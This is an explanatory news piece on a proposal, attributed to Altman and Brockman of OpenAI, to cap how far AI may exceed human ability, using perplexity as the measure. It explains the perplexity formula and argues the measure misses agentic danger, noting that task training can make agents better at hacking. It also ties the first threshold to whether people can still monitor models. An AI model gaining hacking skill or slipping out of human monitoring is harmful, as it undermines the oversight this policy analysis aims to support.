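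On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI can exceed human ability. In "People must remain in control of the future", Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

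They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns the probability p(i) to the token that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(i))

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. A tester could measure perplexity on an internal model before any release, and a fixed limit would catch a developer even if it approached that limit in small steps. Everyone would have to use the same texts and allow for differences in how models split them into tokens.

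Perplexity alone would be a poor measure of an agent's danger. Training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks can make it much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Tools and software also affect what an agent can do, as the two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share weights, would have the same perplexity despite different safeguards. OpenAI's limits would therefore need tests of what an agent can do with its tools and permissions. Altman and Brockman partly recognise this, since they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.
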